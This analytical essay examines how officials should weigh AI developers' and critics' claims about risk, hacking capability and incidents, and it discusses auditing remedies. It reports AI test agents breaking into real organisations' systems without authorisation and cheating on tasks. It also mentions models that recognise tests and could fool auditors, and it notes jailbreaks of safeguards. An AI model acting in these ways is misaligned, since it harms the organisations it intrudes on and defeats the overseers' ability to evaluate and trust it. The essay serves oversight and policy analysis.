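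He relies mainly on a survey by AI Impacts, a research group, for the views of experts outside the companies, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes it. In December 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It received 2,052 replies, analysed 1,580 of them, and published the results in September 2026. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the average estimate was 18%. About 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

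The respondents were mostly academics, and staff at the leading companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. Most respondents therefore had no shares to promote. Believing in an extreme danger had evidently not distracted them from present harms. When asked about the next 30 years, 83% were seriously concerned that AI would help spread false information, while 46% were seriously concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

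But the survey does not show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as company staff. Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction within a decade, while the researchers mostly estimated the chance of extinction or permanent loss of power within a century or with no deadline. Among the researchers, 34% wanted AI to progress faster and 34% wanted it to progress slower. In another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can put the risk at 10% and worry more about something else without contradiction, but that is a much calmer position than Coxon's.

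Only about one researcher in ten replied to AI Impacts. The 51% who gave at least a 10% chance were about 760 people, or 4% of everyone invited, so worried researchers could in principle have been much more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt this, mostly from the 2023 survey. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so were unlikely to have taken part to promote a cause, gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else that year.

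A bigger weakness is that nobody has a reliable way to estimate these probabilities. AI Impacts admits that researchers' forecasts change with the wording of the question. In one outside study, a group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one such result. Even so, the 10% figure is better treated as a reason to take the risk seriously than as a measurement of it.

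Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun. Both began warning publicly about AI in 2023. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton had worked at Google, but he left that year and no longer has a job there to protect.

### Whether the worried are independent of one another

If everybody who warns about AI got the idea from the same few people, a hundred warnings would be worth little more than one, as with Curveball's reports. Some of the best-known people who warn about AI are closely connected. Paul Christiano, who runs no AI company, wrote in September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). But in 2017 he and Amodei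 made up OpenAI's entire safety team. Townhall adds that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's post belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic.

The 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who know least are the least concerned. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them. AI Impacts' finding about researchers who had barely considered the subject suggests that the worry has spread well beyond one movement, though some of those researchers may have repeated what they read in the news.

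The warnings' shared origin matters only to the extent that listeners rely on the word of the people giving them. Anyone can look for a mistake in the argument that a very capable system with the wrong goals would be hard to stop, just as anyone can check a lobbyist's calculation.

Another problem with opinion inside the companies is that people who already worry are more likely to apply. Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for caution, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. Townhall reports that he had taken a scholarship in 2022 from a foundation that also funds AI safety work. If one researcher in ten believed there was a grave danger, and believers were nine times as likely as others to join a particular company, half the researchers there would have believed it before seeing anything inside the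 company.

Coxon's description of the two companies supports this explanation. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not really absorbed the risks, whereas people at Anthropic understand them well. The two companies build similar systems, so their employees probably disagree mainly because of who joined and what their colleagues believe. It would be more informative to know how many employees arrived unworried and changed their minds because of something they saw.

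### What early sincerity shows

Alexander's evidence about Amodei is strong. Amodei was discussing how superintelligence might destroy humanity in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. He therefore passes the test of having said the same thing before he had a motive to say it. By 2017 he was working at OpenAI and hoping that AI developers would cooperate instead of racing. Page Hedley, an adviser Amodei had hired, proposed a coalition of companies that would work with an international body. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept replying, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This suggests that Brockman did not see a joint slowdown as a way to make money.

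Even some hostile critics accept that the worry is sincere. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* accuses the people who warn about AI of wanting power over it, but says that most of them do believe in the danger. The theory that AI company leaders invented the danger to sell shares is very probably false in Amodei's case.

But his early statements cannot support everything he says now. Claude did not exist in 2013, so his fear came from general arguments and not from anything he had seen at Anthropic. The early date makes his sincerity more credible, but it also makes those statements weaker evidence about what current models do. They cover only the danger and the need for cooperation, because he had not yet proposed particular laws, and a sincere man may still prefer the laws that suit his company. He may also be slower to give up a belief once his company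 depends on it.

Alexander's last point, that the plot would be a poor one, is reasonable but weaker. Mowshowitz quotes a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, a result that an advertising campaign would be unlikely to seek. The Trump administration, which could do the companies great harm, also resented the warnings. But companies sometimes adopt bad plans, and a plan that fails with voters can still succeed with investors. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) points out that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Nobody knows whether the warnings raised or lowered that figure.

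### The people who left

Employees who resign to give a warning usually lose money by it, so greed is a poor explanation for the warning. Their warnings combine what they saw with what they expect to happen, and their sacrifice makes only their accounts of what they saw much more believable.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although Alexander says the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Kokotajlo knew directly that OpenAI had asked him to sign, and a document could confirm it. He also thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI will kill everyone. His willingness to lose $2 million is good evidence that he believes this, but it isn't evidence that the estimate is right. He has since started a nonprofit that warns about AI, so he now has a professional interest in the danger as well.

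Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of its shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he did have a financial interest. He said that models knowing when they are being tested was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He was well placed to observe this, and other evidence supports it. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said.

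His admission about Anthropic is more believable because it weakened his own case. It also means that his most quoted statement, that the companies are "gambling with our lives", was a judgement about where the race would lead, not a report of misconduct he had witnessed. Someone who read only the resignation post could easily have mistaken it for such a report.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its framework for handling dangerous models and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He gave up a senior job there in October 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". Outsiders depend on the reports he oversaw, so his opinion of how OpenAI prepares for a launch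 deserves considerable weight. But it is still an opinion about how much care is enough, and Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him arguing that the problem is a culture of "unimpeded optimism".

OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary, as it had just done with GPT-6.1 Astra. Both accounts could be true, since a company can stop one bad model and still rush the others. A claim that OpenAI had skipped a particular test before a particular launch would be easier to check and depend less on Robinson's judgement.

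The people who leave and speak are also a selected group. If a company employs 5,000 people and 1% of them think it reckless, 50 could resign in protest while the other 4,950 see nothing wrong. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledges they are not representative, because it found them through its own contacts and those who agreed to take part were mostly people with something to say. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

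Working inside an AI company does not seem to make people agree about the future. In the interviews, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked there and at OpenAI, put it at about 50%. Kokotajlo's estimate of 80% implies odds 36 times as high as an estimate of 10% does. All three have seen advanced models before the public could, and their estimates would be much closer together if what they saw settled the question.

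### Sceptics with something to lose

Anyone who discounts warnings because of the speaker's interests should discount reassurances for the same reason. A slowdown would reduce demand for AI chips, so chip makers profit from the belief that AI is safe to build quickly. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises Scott Alexander's earlier complaint that critics who say safety rules would help China win the AI race also support selling chips to China. Both positions would serve a chip maker's financial interests.

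LeCun, who isn't worried about extinction, runs a $3 billion AI company that competes with the companies giving the warnings. Sacks is a technology investor. Townhall names Meta as the rival with the most to lose from the rules Amodei wants. Trump has political reasons to dismiss the danger, since AI has driven much of America's recent economic growth.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) are at least open about their position. They work at Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by saying that critics expect this work to destroy the world. If they are right that no observation could count against predictions of doom, that is a serious objection regardless of who makes it.

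The market leaders warn about AI and want rules, while the challengers, investors and suppliers offer reassurance and don't want rules. Each side may be protecting its business, but sincere disagreement explains this pattern about as well, because how much people fear AI affects whether they join a company that promises caution or start one that promises speed.

### What the motive argument leaves standing

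The discount should be largest for an executive's unsupported claims about how powerful the next model will be or which rules would be best. On 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation, including outside audits and government power to block dangerous models. Hot Air objects that the auditors would come from organisations with ties to Anthropic. If so, that is a good reason to choose other auditors, but it does not make AI less dangerous.

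Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A delay is harder to explain as marketing than an essay is, because it sets a company back when its rivals keep going. It would be even stronger evidence if someone outside Anthropic had confirmed its length and cause.

The motive argument also gives almost no reason to doubt the researchers' estimates. Most of the people who made them had nothing to sell, and the worry is older than the companies' share sales. When AI Impacts first asked in 2016, before Anthropic existed, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The estimates are rough, though, and give little support to the claim that disaster is only a few years away.

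## Government decisions made on AI developers' evidence

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it thought too good at hacking to put on general sale. In July OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into another company's systems. American developers have also accused Chinese companies of copying their models. Officials needed to know who was claiming what, what the claimant stood to gain or lose, and who else could check the claim, but they sometimes acted before finding out.

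### Mythos Preview

Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April. Under Project Glasswing, companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase would use the model to secure important software. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called the decision to restrict access unusual.

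Keeping a model off the market costs a company sales, so the restriction was some evidence that Anthropic believed its claim, but it was also excellent publicity. Anthropic committed up to $100 million to the project in credits for using Mythos, but these presumably cost the company less than their face value. Several of its partners sell security products or own shares in Anthropic, so their support was not conclusive either.

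The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was better placed to check. It had early access to the model and had run the same tests on other models since 2023, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out, so it could compare them without using Anthropic's numbers. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved on earlier ones, most clearly in multi-step simulated attacks. The model solved 73% of expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. In three of ten attempts, it also took over an entire simulated company network, which no model had done before.

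But the simulated network had no defenders or security monitoring. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, concluded that the question was still open because AISI could not tell whether Mythos threatened well-defended systems. For example, a model that can beat good defences might pass AISI's test 95% of the time, and one that cannot might pass half the time. A pass would then raise the probability that the model can beat good defences from 50% to only 66%.

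In May AISI tested a newer version, which completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts. The improvement could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour would occur about 18% of the time. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. That result is harder to attribute to luck. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February. Mythos and a model from OpenAI then exceeded even the faster estimate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

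Some sceptics were interested parties too. In *Mythos or mirage*, Jowers (2026) told companies to look past the marketing and consider the burdens of using such a model. He was writing for Airbus Protect, which sells security services, but he relied on AISI's public evaluation.

Anthropic's later evidence is easier to check in principle, but checking it takes longer in practice. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an Anthropic update from 22 May, reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. A program's maintainers can confirm whether a flaw is real. But Anthropic also wrote that people could not verify and fix flaws as fast as AI was finding them, so it would help to know how many of the reported flaws maintainers had confirmed.

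Britain handled Anthropic's April claim well. Within weeks it had its own measurements, which supported much of the claim and showed the limits of the evidence.

### The export order

Two months later the US government acted much faster on a claim about Anthropic's next models. Fable 5 was built on a model called Mythos 5 and had safeguards to stop people using it for hacking. A researcher at Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the report on to officials, according to Tech Policy Press.

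On Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, according to Fortune (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users had lost Fable by about ten that night.

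Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic and was one of the Glasswing partners, so it had reasons to keep quiet. That makes it more likely that its researchers believed what they reported, although Amazon also develops models that compete with Anthropic's. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the source a "highly credible trusted partner", according to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*. In the Admiralty code, that description amounts to a good letter grade for the source's reliability, but it doesn't determine the number grade for the information's credibility.

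Anthropic replied that the technique could find only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other companies' models could find them without any jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in saying so. But the claim about other models was the most important one in the dispute, because if it was true, attackers could switch models and the order would do little good even if Amazon's report was accurate. Suppose misuse of Fable would do harm of 100 and the order itself would do harm of 5. The action threshold would be 5%. If attackers could do 90% of the harm from misuse with other models, the order would prevent harm of only 10, and the threshold would be 50%.

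Testing the claim would have meant giving the same tasks to other models, which would not have taken long. The government had an agency for such work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already evaluated some companies' models, according to ABC News. If officials ran such a test, they did not publish it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, they also had not published the order, their reasons or its legal basis. Tech Policy Press reported that at least one security researcher who saw the underlying work described it as defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak".

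The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Both sources were anonymous, and each came from one side. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for a pause without explaining why. That would fit The Irish Times' report (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026) that Anthropic received no detailed concerns beforehand.

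Another explanation, from a single source, is that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this. Other observers suspected a grudge, because the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. If the government had published its reasons, people could have judged these suspicions.

On the public evidence, Amazon's report of weak safeguards justified urgent testing but probably did not justify cutting off every user that evening. The officials still had a fair case. Anthropic had spent two months publicizing how well Mythos could hack, and AISI had confirmed much of it, so the report deserved attention. The order was also reversible. Commerce let some trusted partners back in after two weeks, and Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude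 Fable 5* records that the department ended the controls on 30 June. Lifting them does not show that the alarm was false, since an official had said at the start that the restrictions might last only a few weeks, while the government strengthened its own defences.

### The incidents of July 2026

On 16 July the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with public models. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

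Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the intruder as a combination of its own models, which had been taking an internal test of hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. Hugging Face had described the break-in before it knew that OpenAI was involved, so it could not have written its account to match OpenAI's. OpenAI could have matched its account to the earlier one, but few companies would falsely admit to a break-in, because the admission invites lawsuits and investigations.

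Other parts of OpenAI's statement deserve less weight. The company called the models' abilities "state-of-the-art" and invited security teams to apply for access. Hugging Face's chief executive said the incident proved the case for open AI, which his company provides. Many headlines called the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, disagreed, saying in an interview for *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the agent had done what it was asked and had cheated.

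OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed. Anthropic could therefore probably have kept the incidents quiet, although Irregular, which helped run the tests, also knew about them. Unlike the manufacturer that announced one pass out of ten, Anthropic also gave the number of runs it searched, which let readers see how rare the incidents were.

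Anthropic still chose how to describe the incidents. It attributed them mainly to a mistake in setting up the tests, listed how they differed from OpenAI's, and said that its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real. It added, correctly, that three incidents are too few to establish a trend. Because Anthropic did not name the organisations, outsiders could not ask them to confirm any of this, the way they could ask Hugging Face.

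AISI then discovered that agents in its own tests had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. AISI found no resulting harm. Most of the actions took place on GitHub, which confirmed that some had broken its rules. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the day it discovered them.

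By these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of its 35. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the nine runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind.

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each asked METR, the outside evaluator, for a review. OpenAI also brought in the AI safety group Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike. METR can catch things that a company missed or preferred to leave out. But its three reviews will not be independent of one another, because they may share any weakness in its methods.

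### What lawmakers did

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow or shut down those systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in and the export order as evidence that the danger is real.

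Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) found that the draft bill was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything, so the break-in did not inspire it. The sponsors deserve credit for describing a risk before the public learned of an example. The export order is much weaker support. Officials based it on a disputed report that they never published, so anyone who cites the order as further proof of danger is counting that report twice.

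It is also unclear how much a kill switch would have helped, because someone has to notice a problem before switching anything off, and Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest of its incidents. The bill's requirements to report incidents and preserve records seem more useful here, though a company can only report incidents it has found. Lieu nevertheless said on 6 August that "unauthorized hacks of other companies" made the bill urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

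Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI for more evidence about the break-in. He wrote on 9 September that the company had "redacted many important details" and gave it until 1 October to answer 16 questions, as Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports. At a hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to tell the public more about such incidents. The senators did not agree on what to do next, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026).

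Two more bills appeared at about this time. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes one that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the other, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. All sides agree that the models in the July incidents entered systems without permission, so neither bill depends much on whose description of those incidents is fairest.

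### Accusations of copying

There is no such agreement about whether Chinese companies copied American models. A developer can train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. This is normal when a company uses its own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models.

In January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the industry with a cheap and capable model called R1, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen signs of distillation, but it did not publish them. Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence". That April, a House committee on China judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had copied American models, relying partly on what OpenAI had told it, and recommended tighter export controls. Much of the evidence may have come from OpenAI, even though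 a newspaper reader could have counted the company, the adviser and the committee as three sources.

Anthropic published more detail in February 2026, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had identified the companies from internet addresses and other account data, and that industry partners had seen some of the same behaviour. The claims are specific enough to check, but Anthropic did not release the records needed to do so. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

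DeepSeek had responded in *Nature* in September 2025 to OpenAI's earlier accusation. It said it had not deliberately trained R1's underlying model on OpenAI's answers, but the web pages it used contained some. If so, a DeepSeek model that calls itself ChatGPT is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because it could have learned the name from those pages. DeepSeek had as much reason to deny copying as OpenAI had to allege it, and its denial did not cover what Anthropic later said about Claude.

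The accusers compete with the companies they accuse and would benefit from rules that held those companies back. Anthropic argued that the copying strengthened the case for restricting exports of AI chips to China, because copying on this scale also requires advanced chips. Others could conclude instead that chip controls achieve less if a company can learn so much by questioning a competitor's model. Even a proven accusation would therefore not settle the argument over chips. It would give much more direct support to stricter checks on who can open an account.

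Congress could have asked OpenAI and Anthropic to show their records in confidence to a government laboratory. Anthropic's accusation is plausible and fairly detailed, but until somebody independent examines those records, it is one company's account of its rivals.

### Three stories that spread before anyone checked

People other than developers also make claims about AI that outsiders cannot check. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said that when its operator told it to spare a target, it killed the operator. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which organised the conference, published a summary, and newspapers around the world repeated the story.

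The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. His job made him seem an ideal witness, and he had no obvious reason to invent the story, but a reporter could have asked him when the test took place and who ran it. The Air Force had its own reasons to deny the story, but Hamilton's correction is more convincing because it embarrassed him.

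The next claim looked much better supported. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rogers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about 1,018 scientists at an unnamed company. He reported that those who used an AI tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patent applications. Two eminent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work.

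In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research asked the economists who had praised the student's paper how the tool worked and whether the experiment had really happened. They could not answer and took the matter to MIT. After a confidential review, MIT announced in May that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked the site hosting the paper to remove it. The economists' praise had added nothing to the evidence that the experiment took place, because they had relied on the student for that as well.

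In 2025 researchers at MIT's business school and Safe Security published a working paper that attributed about 80% of some 2,800 ransomware attacks to criminals using AI. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Safe Security sells cybersecurity software, so it had a commercial interest in the claim. That autumn the security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the paper counted well-known criminal groups as users of AI without evidence that they were. Other specialists also criticized the paper, and MIT took it down.

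Safe Security stood to gain if customers feared AI attacks, but Beaumont could see what was wrong without knowing that, because he knew the groups. A reader who did not know them would have had to rely on MIT's name, which made a vendor's claim look like an independent finding.

None of these three claims is known to have been the basis of a law or an official order. But they became part of what people believed about AI, and they may have reached officials through newspapers.

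### Who could check, and when

| Claim | Who could confirm it | What officials did | When the checking came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability | AISI | Britain tested it | Before any restriction by a government |
| Jailbreak of Fable 5 | US government testers and other developers | Restricted both models | No published test before the order |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, from its own records | Proposed laws and held a hearing | Before the bills were announced, but after the first was drafted |
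| Copying by Chinese companies | Anyone given the developers' records | Cited it in arguments for export controls | No independent check published |
| Drone, materials and ransomware stories | The Air Force, MIT and security specialists | No known law or order | After the stories had spread |

Confirmation came fastest at Hugging Face, which had its own records and could publish them without OpenAI's permission. AISI needed Anthropic to give it the model, and checking the copying accusations requires records that only the companies hold. In the jailbreak case, officials could have compared Fable with other models without Anthropic's cooperation, so the lack of a published test is harder to excuse.

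## Audits, penalties and protected disclosure

Officials who cannot check a developer's statements themselves can make those statements more trustworthy by having someone else check them, punishing false ones, or protecting employees who contradict their employer.

Suppose a developer would call its model safe 90% of the time if the model were safe and 60% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the statement raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to only 60%. If an auditor blocked four in five false statements and let every true one through, an unsafe model would be called safe 12% of the time instead of 60%, and the statement would raise the probability from 50% to 88%.

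A penalty lowers the false-report rate only if the company expects to lose more by lying than it gains. If a false statement would earn $50 million and had a 10% chance of coming to light, a fine of $1 million would cost the company $100,000 on average. The fine would have to exceed $500 million to make lying unprofitable, unless damage to the company's reputation made up the difference. A company can also avoid a penalty for false statements by saying less, so the law has to require disclosure as well. Trial registers play a similar role by letting readers count the missing results.

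Protecting employees makes a lie more likely to come out, which also makes any fine a better deterrent. Suppose 20 employees know that the developer's statement is false. If each has a 1% chance of speaking up, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. If protection raises each person's chance to 10%, that rises to 88%. Protection also makes silence stronger evidence that the developer is telling the truth. If nobody contradicts the developer, the probability that its model is safe rises from 60% to 65% without protection and to more than 92% with it. These figures assume that the employees decide independently. If they all fear the same boss, their silence is much weaker evidence.

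### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers can rarely measure how often auditors mislead, because the truth has to be established separately. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured this in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 the most polluting plants there have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. An auditor could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. But plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

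The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 they randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
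- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

At the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. The results did not affect anyone's pay or go to the regulator.

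Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges' readings put 59% of them over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges'. An auditor inventing a reading would naturally choose one that was legal but not suspiciously low.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Assuming auditors never reported a legal reading as over the limit, the share of over-limit readings they falsely reported as within it fell from about 65% to about 14%. The likelihood ratio of a report that a plant was within the limit therefore rose from about 1.5 to about 7.

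Auditors reported differently because of the new system, not because they had become more honest. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid it than at plants that had hired it. Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, and the dirtiest had improved most. Plants had good reason to reduce pollution, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment.

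Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant in the new system got all of them. They argue that each part would be weak alone, because back-checks do little if plants can still hire whoever is most lenient, and a plant can bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody checks the work. They found some evidence that paying for accuracy brought a further improvement, though this evidence did not come from the random assignment.

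### What it implies for AI auditors

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can get a favorable report without bribery, because auditors who want more work have a reason to become known as lenient. Gujarat's rules on auditor rotation and certificates did not prevent this.

The conflict is worse if the auditor also sells the company other services, because an unwelcome finding could lose it both contracts. American law already restricts what else financial auditors and credit rating agencies may sell to the companies they assess. The same restriction makes sense for AI auditors. The 2025 California report on frontier AI policy recommended outside assessment largely because developers cannot find every risk in their own systems, and independent people with different expertise may see what they miss. An assessor who hopes to sell the developer a repair, or who designed the safeguard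 under review, lacks that independence.

Parts of the Gujarat system would be hard to copy for AI. A pollution reading has a unit, a legal limit and a standard method, so a college could repeat it ten days later and expect a similar result. Andrew Strait, who recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, said in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that AI has no universal standards for safety tests. Even a careful test may reveal little about real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the test's particular settings.

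A model that recognises tests could also behave well for both the auditor and the person checking the auditor, so their agreement would prove little. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms to assign and a regulator that could shut plants down, while American AI companies face no federal regulator of that kind.

But back-checks could still cover simpler questions, such as whether a developer ran the tests it described, how many it ran, and whether it is selling the model it tested. A central fund could pay for AI audits regardless of the type of test.

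### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan so far for auditing the leading AI developers. Outsiders with access to confidential information would verify a company's safety and security claims. They would examine the whole company, because auditors who looked only at the main product could correctly find it safe and never learn of a more dangerous model that only the staff use. The plan has four levels, and each includes the access of the levels below it.

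| Level | Length and main access | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of favourable tests | Hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
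| 3. High | Years; full access to all models, training data and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
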